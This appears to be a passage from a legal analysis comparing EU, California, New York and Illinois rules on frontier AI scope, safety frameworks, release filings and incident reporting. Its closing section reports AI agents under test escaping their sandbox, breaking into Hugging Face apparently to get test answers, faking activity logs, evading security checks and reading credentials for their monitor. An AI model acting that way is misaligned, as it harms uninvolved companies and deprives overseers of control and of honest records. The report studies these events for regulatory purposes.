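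Harrow has not done this. The Act's definition also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Kodama and Chen likewise describe the safety requirements as binding companies whose models are deployed in the EU. But Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, leaves some doubt. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

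Harrow's engineers use the model to write code, perhaps including code for products that Harrow sells in Europe. The Commission, and eventually the Court of Justice, would decide whether that makes the model "essential" to those products. Harrow's position is good because a recital cannot override the Act's articles. It would weaken if Harrow planned to release the model later, since the Commission considers a model's life to begin with its first large training run.

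The state laws apply to Harrow much more easily. A person becomes a frontier developer by starting to train a frontier model, even if no one outside the company ever uses it. Release matters only for the transparency report, which is due when the company deploys the model by making it available to a third party. Giving it to an outside firm mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. Illinois adds research to that exception, so lending the model to university economists for a study might require a report in California but not in Illinois.

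Harrow therefore publishes no report on the model, but it must still produce a framework, incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Because it must publish the framework on its website despite never having sold a frontier model, competitors can infer that it has one. If the model is connected to New York or Illinois, Harrow must also file a disclosure statement, and both states will publish the names of the companies that have filed.

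New York's *S. 8828* applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". If Harrow trained its model in Texas and only its Californian staff used it, the law would not apply, even though Harrow has an office in Manhattan. If a researcher in that office started using the model, it would arguably be operating partly in New York. The Act doesn't define "operating", so Harrow would need to control where staff can log in from or assume that the law applies.

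With this limit, New York can partly answer the objection that it regulates activity in California. But for a covered model, the Act still requires a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, wherever that use takes place. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they conduct academic research.

SB 53 has no equivalent clause on where it applies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that it may apply outside California, and Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that the governor presented it as a blueprint beyond the state's borders. A court would probably still require some connection to California before letting the state fine anyone. Illinois requires its disclosure statement only for models developed, deployed or operated in the state, but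 puts no such limit on its other duties.

### Changes to the thresholds in 2026

New York made the biggest change. Its original law defined a large developer by spending on computing. The March 2026 amendment replaced this with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster. A company like Dunmore, which spends heavily on training but earns little, might have had to meet New York's full set of duties under the old test and now has to meet only the basic ones. Illinois adopted the same two figures in July.

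California may be the next to change which models and developers its law covers. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check this. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments until 1 June 2026. In August 2026, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no report as filed.

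A recommendation has no effect unless the legislature acts on it. If California then raised its threshold to 10^27 while New York and Illinois stayed at 10^26, a company selling nationwide would still have to plan around the lower threshold. It would no longer have to file in California for some models, but it would have one more threshold to track.

The European Commission can change the 10^25 presumption through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole Act. Kodama and Chen's guide still listed 10^25 as the EU figure in January 2026.

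### One wide rule or a sorted list

None of these differences creates a true conflict. California has no rule about Marlow's model, so Marlow cannot break California law by notifying the Commission. The London reinsurers lost their case for much the same reason.

However, because the laws differ in scope, a filing under one can expose a company to liability under another. The EU notice gives a government the company's computing estimate, which none of the state filings require. Suppose Marlow tells the Commission that its model will use 1.2×10^26 operations, then publishes nothing in California on the ground that the model is under 10^26. If the notice came to light, California's Attorney General would have a strong case. A request for exemption creates a similar risk. If Dunmore tells the Commission that its model is well behind the leaders while its sales team tells customers that it matches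 them, one of those statements will look false.

A developer can avoid sorting its models by law if it treats every model above 10^25 operations as covered by all four laws from the first day of training, wherever and however people use it. This is sensible for companies whose main models all exceed 10^26 operations and sell worldwide, because sorting would exempt few of their models. Treating a model as covered by all three state laws is sensible for almost every developer, since the thresholds match and, as Davis Wright Tremaine observes, developers of advanced models will operate in those states and nationwide anyway.

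Volunteering would burden Marlow and Dunmore more. Marlow would publish frameworks and submit summaries that no state requires, and Dunmore would take on the duties of companies many times its size. Volunteering can also add legal risk, because the clauses that penalize departures from a framework don't explicitly require the breach to involve a frontier model. A developer that extended its framework to smaller models could defend itself by pointing out that the laws define catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, but it would be safer to state in the framework which commitments are voluntary.

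For companies like these two, sorting models between the EU and the states is worth the effort. They need a register that lists each model's running total of computing, where people use it, and whether anyone outside the company has access. The EU already expects providers to track computing, so the states' threshold only requires a second alert on the same total.

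## One safety framework for several regulators

Frontier AI developers increasingly have to write down how they manage their models' risks. California already requires a published safety framework, and New York will from 1 January 2027 and Illinois a year later. In the EU, companies that signed the Code of Practice must already give the AI Office a framework. One document can meet nearly all of these requirements. The main drawback is that a state can fine a developer for breaking the promises in its framework, possibly including promises that the state's own law doesn't require.

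### One document or two

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a new Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, so that the company can describe what it considers best practice even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and will deal with other legal requirements in separate documents.

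OpenAI (2026) made a similar choice on 28 May with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework for the EU. OpenAI keeps its voluntary Preparedness Framework separate because it includes practices the law does not require, may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal computing thresholds.

Google has one safety framework, which it last updated in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a member of the research group GovAI, notes that Google does not appear to have written a separate compliance framework. Its author tentatively welcomes this, because the author and colleagues think the other companies did not need separate safety and compliance frameworks.

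The Code seems to have influenced Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which raised the recommended security for several dangerous capabilities to protect against insiders and non-state attackers. Kodama and Chen list those threats as the minimum that the Code expects companies to defend against.

Meta also appears to use one document, its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it updated on 8 April (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). The framework includes plans to give authorities summaries of risk from internal use and to protect employees who report that the public faces a "specific and substantial danger", a phrase also used in SB 53.

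Meta has less reason to follow the Code's layout because it refused to sign. In ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*, Meta's Joel Kaplan argued that the EU's "over-reach" would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe.

xAI signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so it needs a framework for the AI Office as well as one for California. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) counts it among five developers, with the four above, that published and updated fuller frameworks as American and EU deadlines approached. The institute considers that these frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions.

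### The required contents

California and New York list the same ten topics in almost the same words, so one document can cover both lists. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate text requires it to describe "in detail how" it "handles" each one. A description detailed enough for New York also satisfies California. Both laws require the developer to comply with its framework, so New York's duty is no stronger on that point.

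The Code covers most of the same topics but organises them around deciding whether the risk from a model is low enough to accept. The table compares the Code's framework with the ten state topics.

| Topic in the state laws | What the Code's framework adds or changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | The framework must be state of the art | Compatible difference |
| Capability thresholds | Risk tiers, including for manipulation, and estimates of when models will reach higher tiers | Compatible difference |
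| Safeguards | Safeguards matched to each tier | Duplication, for the risks that all the laws cover |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | A reasoned decision that the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | Compatible difference |
| Use of third parties | How outside input, including from governments, affects decisions | Compatible difference |
| Updates | A yearly check that the company has followed its framework | Compatible difference |
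| Security of unreleased weights | Protection at least against insiders and attackers other than states | Compatible difference |
| Incident response | A wider range of incidents | Compatible difference |
| Internal governance | Who is responsible for which risks | Duplication |
| Risk from internal use | No separate topic for models that the developer never releases | Compatible difference |

None of these rows contains a true conflict, because a developer can follow the stricter rule or add a paragraph where only one law requires it.

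The May 2026 version of OpenAI's safety framework states that the company "may solicit" input from outside experts and that this "may include" independent evaluators. That probably meets California's requirement that the company describe its approach to outside experts, but New York's new office could reasonably ask when OpenAI uses evaluators and how their findings affect a release.

The passage on internal use has a similar problem. OpenAI applies its process to released models and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Both states require a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and mention circumvention only as an example. OpenAI may well do more than it describes, but it would be safer to describe the rest before New York's duty begins.

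### Risks that only some laws name

The Code names four risks: weapons capable of mass harm, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the distortion of human behaviour, for example through influence operations or election interference. The state laws have no equivalent to this risk. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control.

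Google sets a capability threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has no risk tiers for it. It believes monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. The AI Office could question whether this approach is enough for a company that signed the Code. Meta's framework currently focuses on cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control, not manipulation.

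The definitions of cyber risk also differ, though less obviously. The Code covers models that help human hackers, while the state definition requires the model to act with no meaningful human oversight. Much of what a developer writes about hackers misusing its model is therefore written for the EU.

A developer's framework can also cover too little to satisfy the states. Their definition includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which Meta's three areas leave out. OpenAI includes them but explains that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. That seems a better answer to California than omitting the topic, because it tells the reader where the assessment stops.

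### The full text and the published version

The states require developers to publish the framework itself on their websites and explain any redactions. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full, unredacted text, and the public may see only a summary.

OpenAI calls its published document a summary of its Safety and Security Framework, which suggests that the AI Office has a longer version. OpenAI would then have three documents, counting its Preparedness Framework. It could still use one text as the source for both the EU and state versions. It would send the full text to the AI Office, remove anything it may redact or that only the EU requires, and publish the rest as its state framework.

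The full and published versions of the framework must not contradict each other. If the full version treated a model as dangerous after it passed three tests but the published version mentioned only one, a state attorney general who obtained the full version could argue that the published one was misleading. Estimates of when future models will become dangerous need particular care. The Code calls for them but state laws do not, and OpenAI's published document contains none. If a developer tells the AI Office that it expects a model to reach the next tier by summer, it should not suggest to the public that the danger is remote.

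### Update deadlines

California and New York both require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. California's review requirement already applies, so a company that published its framework in December 2025 should be finishing its first review now.

The Code also calls for an assessment of the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if the company has reason to think it has not followed the framework or that the framework no longer works. The assessment covers both the framework's quality and the company's compliance with it. The company has five business days after confirming a new version to give it to the AI Office.

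A developer that adopts a material change on Monday 1 February 2027 should send the new version to the AI Office by 8 February and publish it with a justification by 3 March. It can meet both deadlines by doing everything in the first week. It can also do one yearly review for all the laws if it uses the Code's longer list of questions. OpenAI has a similar procedure, in which it does a yearly assessment and publicly records material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days.

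### Fines for breaking a framework

California can already fine large developers for violating their own safety frameworks, and New York will be able to starting in January. Only the states' attorneys general can sue for these penalties. A first violation could cost a developer up to $1 million in each state, and Illinois could add its own penalty once its framework requirement takes effect in 2028.

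These are small sums for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but neither law defines how to count violations. If a company skipped a promised test on six models, an attorney general could argue that it had committed six violations.

Both states ban misleading statements, including misleading claims about following a framework, but excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Neither state makes this exception for breaking the framework itself, so a company that honestly misread its own promise could still owe a penalty, although the amount depends on how serious the violation was.

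A promise written for Europe can create liability under SB 53. OpenAI's document commits it to decide every six months whether to update the model reports for its most capable models. That schedule comes from the Code, and SB 53 has no equivalent. If OpenAI let eight months pass without deciding, California's Attorney General could argue that the promise concerns how OpenAI manages the risks of its frontier models, and that OpenAI made it in the document it calls its framework under SB 53. OpenAI could answer that the passage begins with models subject to the EU AI Act, and that one of the exceptions to the schedule cites the Code. That answer has some force, but the schedule itself applies "in any event" to OpenAI's "most capable frontier models", and the same model can be subject to both laws. OpenAI would be in a stronger position if the document stated that the promise was made only for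 the EU.

A promise about manipulation should be safer because both states define a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and influence operations normally fall outside that definition. The same reasoning could apply to many promises about human hackers. The reasoning is weaker if the company has labelled the entire document its state framework, as OpenAI has. OpenAI also uses the term "systemic" for the risks under both laws, which makes it harder to tell which promises it made for which government.

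A developer can avoid liability for departing from its framework by changing the framework first, since both states allow changes if the company publishes them with reasons. However, the company has 30 days to publish a change, so it could drop a safeguard on 1 February, release a model without it on 10 February and publish the change on 3 March. For three weeks, people using the model would be relying on a promise the company had already withdrawn. An attorney general could call the old version on the website misleading, so the company should publish the change before the release.

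### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with frontier safety laws.

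To win a penalty for the alleged breach of OpenAI's framework, California's Attorney General would have to show that the framework required a particular safeguard for such a model and that the company left it out.

The Attorney General would also have to establish which document was OpenAI's framework under SB 53. In February it was most likely the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May. If a group made the same complaint about a model released today, OpenAI could answer that the Preparedness Framework is voluntary and that SB 53 penalises only departures from the Frontier Governance Framework.

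That answer is good but not conclusive. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, and the Preparedness Framework also contains protocols for managing severe risks. The legislature's findings use the term "frontier AI frameworks" for the policies that companies adopted voluntarily before the law. OpenAI states that its two documents "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers of the newer one to an appendix of the older one for details on how it governs releases. But the law requires "a" framework, and OpenAI has clearly identified which one it means. A court would probably accept that choice.

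OpenAI could still be liable for what it says about its voluntary Preparedness Framework. If it falsely told the public that it had applied every safeguard in the framework, the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk could apply.

### Ways to limit the risk

One response is to write a narrow framework that contains only what California and New York require. This reduces the number of promises a state can enforce, but a company that signed the Code would still need to give the AI Office material on manipulation and the other additions. Companies also have a reason to draft vaguely, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to do something "as appropriate". That may help explain the weak frameworks that the Future of Life Institute found. New York's requirement to describe practices in detail should make vagueness harder to defend from January.

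Another option is a common core with an annex for each law. The core would cover the risks that all the laws address, in the detail New York requires. An EU annex would hold the material on manipulation, the forecasts and the six-month schedule for model reports. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests such a core is practical. METR based it mainly on the Code and also drew on elements common to companies' existing policies, but the draft has placeholder sections and METR does not claim it fully meets the Code.

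Each annex should state which law it serves and which company is responsible. OpenAI already names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the Code. Even with these labels, a state might be able to enforce a promise made in an EU annex. A promise about loss of control concerns catastrophic risk wherever it appears, and publishing the annex with the rest of the framework would help an attorney general argue that the annex is part of the state framework. A developer could send the annex only to the AI Office and publish a summary, but the public would then learn less.

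Anthropic and OpenAI instead keep their voluntary policies separate from their compliance documents, which lets them set ambitious goals without risking a fine each time they miss one. The separation also weakens a benefit that Anthropic saw in SB 53. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic noted that developers would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face penalties. It later wrote that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning commitments as their models became more capable. If a court accepts the separation, that protection covers only the compliance document, and the company can change its voluntary policy without giving the state a reason.

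For a company that sells in both Europe and the United States, a core with annexes seems the best of these options. The company can describe its shared safeguards once, instead of in several documents that may become inconsistent, and each regulator can see which promises the company made to it. The company should still expect a state to treat anything in the core as enforceable, so it should include there only promises it has the staff and procedures to keep.

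### One voluntary report for many governments

The G7 has already tried a common report. Its Hiroshima process, begun in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer one questionnaire on topics including risk assessment, security, governance and incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers for any government to read. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

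The Hiroshima questionnaire shows that governments can agree on common questions and that developers will answer them. Agreement was easier because the questionnaire sets no risk thresholds, the OECD does not certify that a company's answers are adequate, and a company that stays out pays no fine. California and New York do not accept a Hiroshima report in place of a safety framework. At most, a developer can cite the Hiroshima code of conduct when describing how it uses international standards, the first of the ten topics the states require a framework to cover.

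A developer's report to the OECD can also create liability, because California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to documents that the law requires. If the developer describes its safeguards more favorably to the OECD than in its framework, the Attorney General can compare the two statements. The developer would do better to copy its answers from the published framework and update both on the same day.

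## What must be filed or published when a model is released

A safety framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, but many other documents are due when the developer releases a particular model. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of its most capable model, with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its extra safeguards stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

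Only the EU's and California's duties applied on that date. If Anthropic released the same model in February 2027, it would also have to file or publish documents in New York and Illinois. The system card covers most of what the states require but only part of what the EU requires.

### The public report in the states

The transparency report is due by release day for both new frontier models and "substantially modified" versions of existing ones. No state reviews the report beforehand. The items in the table come from California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which New York and Illinois follow almost word for word. The last three rows apply only to large developers.

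| Required item | Where a system card can carry it |
|---|---|
| Developer's website | The cover page, where Anthropic prints its web address |
| A way for a person to contact the developer | A contact form or address, since a home page alone may not be enough |
| Release date | The cover page, dated 1 September 2026 |
| Supported languages and types of output | An explicit list, since test scores don't show which languages the developer supports |
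| Intended uses | The executive summary, where Anthropic describes general availability and strengths in coding and knowledge work |
| General restrictions on use | The passage on blocked biology and cybersecurity tasks, with the terms of use |
| Catastrophic risk assessments and their results | The risk evaluations, if the card identifies those done under the state framework |
| How far third-party evaluators took part | The same evaluations, with a statement if no outsider took part |
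| Other steps taken under the framework | The account of safeguards and the release decision |

Anthropic doesn't need to copy these items into a separate form. Under the New York State Senate text, a developer that publishes them "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card" is "deemed in compliance with the applicable paragraph". California and Illinois have the same rule. A 200-page card that omitted the supported languages would still not comply.

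Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Its system-card rule covers the two paragraphs that list the items, but not the separate paragraph on format. The legislature did not define "machine-readable", so a company that published only a PDF would have to argue that a PDF qualifies. Also posting the summaries as a structured data file would avoid the argument.

The card must also cover the assessments the developer made under its frontier AI framework. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, and the model's *System Card* (2026) lists evaluations under the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which is separate from its SB 53 framework. The same tests may well serve both. If so, the developer should state this in the card, so that an attorney general can't argue that the required summaries are missing.

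A version that only selected customers can use will usually need a report too, but one card can cover both versions, as Anthropic's does.

New York requires a report when a developer deploys a model, so Anthropic won't owe the state a report on Fable 5.1 in January 2027. It will owe one if it later deploys a substantially modified version there. The developer decides what counts as substantial, and its framework must explain how it decides.

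### The EU model report

Anthropic signed the Code of Practice, so it must give the AI Office a model report by the time it places a model on the EU market. It can remove only what national security laws require it to remove, such as classified test results on nuclear weapons. It can't remove trade secrets, although U.S. state laws let it cut those from the public version.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires much more detail than the states do.

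| Subject | State transparency report, public | EU model report, to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Intended uses, languages, types of output, restrictions | Architecture, training method and data, capabilities, system prompt, differences between versions |
| Evaluations | Summaries of assessments and results | All relevant results, how the developer ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each |
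| Decision to release | Steps taken under the framework | Why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and what would undermine that judgement |
| Safeguards and security | Only as part of those steps | All safeguards and their limitations, and all security measures |
| Outside evaluators | Extent of their involvement | Their reports where confidentiality allows, or the reason for having none |
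| Future plans | None | How the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months |

A developer can refer to information it has already given the AI Office. Anthropic could send its system card as the basis of its model report and add the missing material.

The reasons for release are the hardest part to reuse. A developer can meet the state duty by summarising its results and the steps it took, but for the EU it must also set out the conditions under which its case for release would fail. For example, a developer may consider a model safe because it can't complete a cyberattack on its own. If the developer later connects the model to a tool that makes such attacks possible, it must update the report before offering that version in the EU.

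The Code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. For a release on 1 September 2026, the delay would have ended on 22 September. The interim report must contain the full case for release and any developments that change the wider risk, such as a new training technique. The delay therefore gives the developer more time to write up its evidence, but not to decide whether the model is safe. It is also of limited use to a company that releases in California on the same day, because California allows no delay for the public summaries.

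The deadline is different if Fable 5.1 is a further-trained version of an earlier model. The Commission would treat the two as one model, so Anthropic would update the existing report. It would have to finish the new risk assessment and the update before release, then give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. If it confirmed the update on release day, access would have been due by 8 September. The states require the same report for a new model as for a substantially modified one.

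After release, a serious incident, a near miss or a better testing method can also require an update. Under the Code's six-month schedule for a developer's most capable models, the next update for Fable 5.1 would be due by 1 March 2027. The Code waives this update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will reach the market within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

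Opus 5 might qualify for the last exception because Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, but the Code requires the developer to justify that claim for each systemic risk. California has no such exception, so even a less capable frontier model needs a full transparency report there.

### Documentation for regulators and customers

The EU also requires documents from developers of ordinary general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. They also give relevant information to "downstream providers", companies that build the model into their own products. For example, a Berlin company building a medical chatbot on Fable 5.1 needs to know the model's limits.

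The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes a standard form for this documentation. Developers can fill in some of it from a system card, but the state laws don't require the information that downstream companies need. Article 53 of the AI Act also requires a public summary of the content used for training, but the state reports have no field for training data.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

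Summaries of risk from internal use are due every three months, regardless of when the model is released. If engineers start using a model in July and customers get it in September, the developer may have to report the risks of internal use to California before it publishes the system card.

In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In New York, the Department of Financial Services must agree to the schedule. The Illinois wording is unclear on whether the agency must agree to the schedule itself or only to later updates. A developer that wants one date for all three states should settle it with New York first.

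A developer must summarise "any assessment", so it may have nothing to send for a quarter in which it made none. It can't rely on this for long, because it must follow its own framework, which has to cover risk from internal use.

A developer can send the same internal-use summary to California, Illinois and New York. California and Illinois exempt these summaries from their public records laws. New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error, because it covers internal-use reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, since New York's Act requires a confidential way to submit the summaries.

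New York can pass the summaries to other government bodies, while the corresponding Illinois clause mentions only incident reports. A developer should therefore assume that other regulators may read the summaries it sends to New York, and should check them against its EU model report. The EU report must describe how the company has used the model, including to build or test other models.

### New York's disclosure statement

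New York bars developers from operating models unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their share of the law's costs. This applies to models already in use, so Anthropic will need a statement to keep operating Fable 5.1 there from 1 January 2027.

The statement describes the company rather than the model, so a new model doesn't normally require a new statement. It gives the company's business names, its main address and New York offices, three contacts and its major owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. A company must renew the statement when its information materially changes, so a private company would probably have to renew it after a funding round that gives a new investor 5%.

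The Act does not set the fee amount. The department divides its costs among large developers in "pro rata shares", without specifying whether these are equal or based on size. Because so few companies are covered, each could pay a substantial part of those costs.

After notice and a hearing, a developer without a current statement can owe $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fee. The Attorney General can also seek the Act's larger penalties for failing to send a required document. Illinois requires nearly the same statement, and its fee covers the current year's estimated costs and any shortfall from earlier years.

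### What the system card leaves over

For a release in February 2027, a complete system card would leave a large developer with the following work.

| Law | What the card covers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| California (binds now) | The transparency report | Internal-use summaries |
| New York (from 1 January 2027) | The transparency report | Internal-use summaries, disclosure statement and fee |
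| Illinois (from 1 January 2027) | The transparency report, if the risk summaries are machine-readable | Internal-use summaries, disclosure statement and fee |
| EU (binds now for models on the market since 2 August 2025) | Part of the model description and test results | The rest of the model report, technical documentation, information for downstream companies and the training-data summary |

The state reports and internal-use summaries are mostly duplication. The EU documents are different, but the duties are compatible because a developer can write the longer report and publish a shorter one.

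### Whether the order of filings can clash

None of these laws requires a developer to delay one filing until another regulator has responded, so the developer can prepare everything in advance, then publish the card and give the AI Office access on the same morning.

SB 53 sets no geographical limit, so if Anthropic opened a model to customers in Berlin on Monday and in San Francisco on Friday, the law's plain wording would require the Californian report by Monday. The EU report is due when the model reaches the EU market, so launching first in San Francisco would not make it due any earlier.

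If the AI Office objected to a model a week after its release, Anthropic could lawfully withdraw it everywhere or only in Europe. It could keep selling the model in the United States because California requires only disclosure. If Anthropic added safeguards instead, the new version might count as substantially modified. It would then need new transparency reports in the states and an updated model report before release in the EU, so one objection from the AI Office could create work under all four laws.

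The objection could also lead to further liability. For example, the system card might describe the risk of cyberattacks as low, and the AI Office might then show that the tests behind that claim were flawed. Even if the original statement was reasonable and made in good faith, the company would have a weaker defence against a claim that it had misled the public if it repeated the statement after reading the AI Office's analysis.

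### The Commission's power to restrict a model

New York's Act does not expressly let its new office order a model off the market. The European Commission has that power under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has been able to use this power for newer models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can also request safety measures if its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU.

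Before making a request under Article 93, the Commission can begin a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the company's commitments binding and close the matter. Under Article 101, a company that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, the maximum fine is far more than any penalty in the state laws.

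It is unclear whether the Commission had used Article 93 by 4 December 2026, four months after the power took effect. Outsiders might not know about an early case, because a dialogue could take place in private. They would be much more likely to notice a forced withdrawal, since European customers would lose access to the model.

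## One incident, several reporting deadlines: the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

A developer can prepare its release documents weeks in advance, but it often has to report an incident before it understands what happened. OpenAI faced this problem in July 2026. By 9 July, AI agents that it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their isolated test environment and reached the open internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

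*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the breach the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems by themselves. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

New York's and Illinois's reporting duties did not yet apply in July, so the dates given for them here are hypothetical.

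### The states' definition

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that all three state laws define a critical safety incident identically. The definition has four categories.

| Critical safety incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
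| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Far below the threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

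In July, Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They doubted that the breach met every part of the deception category, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents might simply have used every available means to finish their task.

Reports published on 26 August make it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found agents evading automated security checks at both companies. The agents made less effort to avoid humans.

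The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, so the exclusion would not cover any deception of OpenAI during the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes SB 53's exclusion too broadly, as expressly covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

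The hardest part to prove is "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, and both behaviours appear in the states' definition of catastrophic risk. They also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that monitored them. But the damage was limited, and the breach was far from a disaster that kills dozens of people. OpenAI could also argue that the breach revealed an existing risk without increasing it. OpenAI could reasonably have decided not to report, but the August evidence makes that decision harder to defend.

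Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, agreed that no report was due. He told California lawmakers on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before the reports about faked logs came out, and his answer would not bind a court.

The California State Assembly's background paper for that hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the duty too narrowly. It mentions death, bodily injury and more than $1 billion in damage but leaves out deception. It also describes the law as covering only developers with over $500 million in revenue, although smaller frontier developers must report incidents too.

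The state laws cover models that are still being tested, and California and New York require the report to state whether the incident involved internal use.

### The EU's definition

The EU's list of reportable harms is broader, but its duties depend on whether a model is on the EU market. The Next Web notes that the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal research model OpenAI never released, so Article 55 may not cover it. That is a journalist's reading, and the Commission could disagree.

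A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the attack. The California State Assembly's paper quotes a Politico report that one of the two models was already public. If Sol was on the EU market in July, OpenAI probably had to report Sol's part in the attack. OpenAI had switched off Sol's safety filters for the test, but that alone would probably not make it a different model, since the Commission treats a provider's later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle.

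The breach would also have to be a "serious incident". The AI Act lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A regulator could call that serious harm to property, though a company could dispute it.

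OpenAI has less room to argue that it had nothing to report, because it signed the Code of Practice. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets a reporting deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach" and expressly includes cyberattacks. A company that did not sign, such as Meta, would have only the Act's list to go by and could make that argument more easily.

### The deadlines

The last column of the table shows when each report would have been due if the developer's time to report started on 20 July.

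| Law | Trigger | Deadline and recipient | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (binds now) | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, to Cal OES | 4 August |
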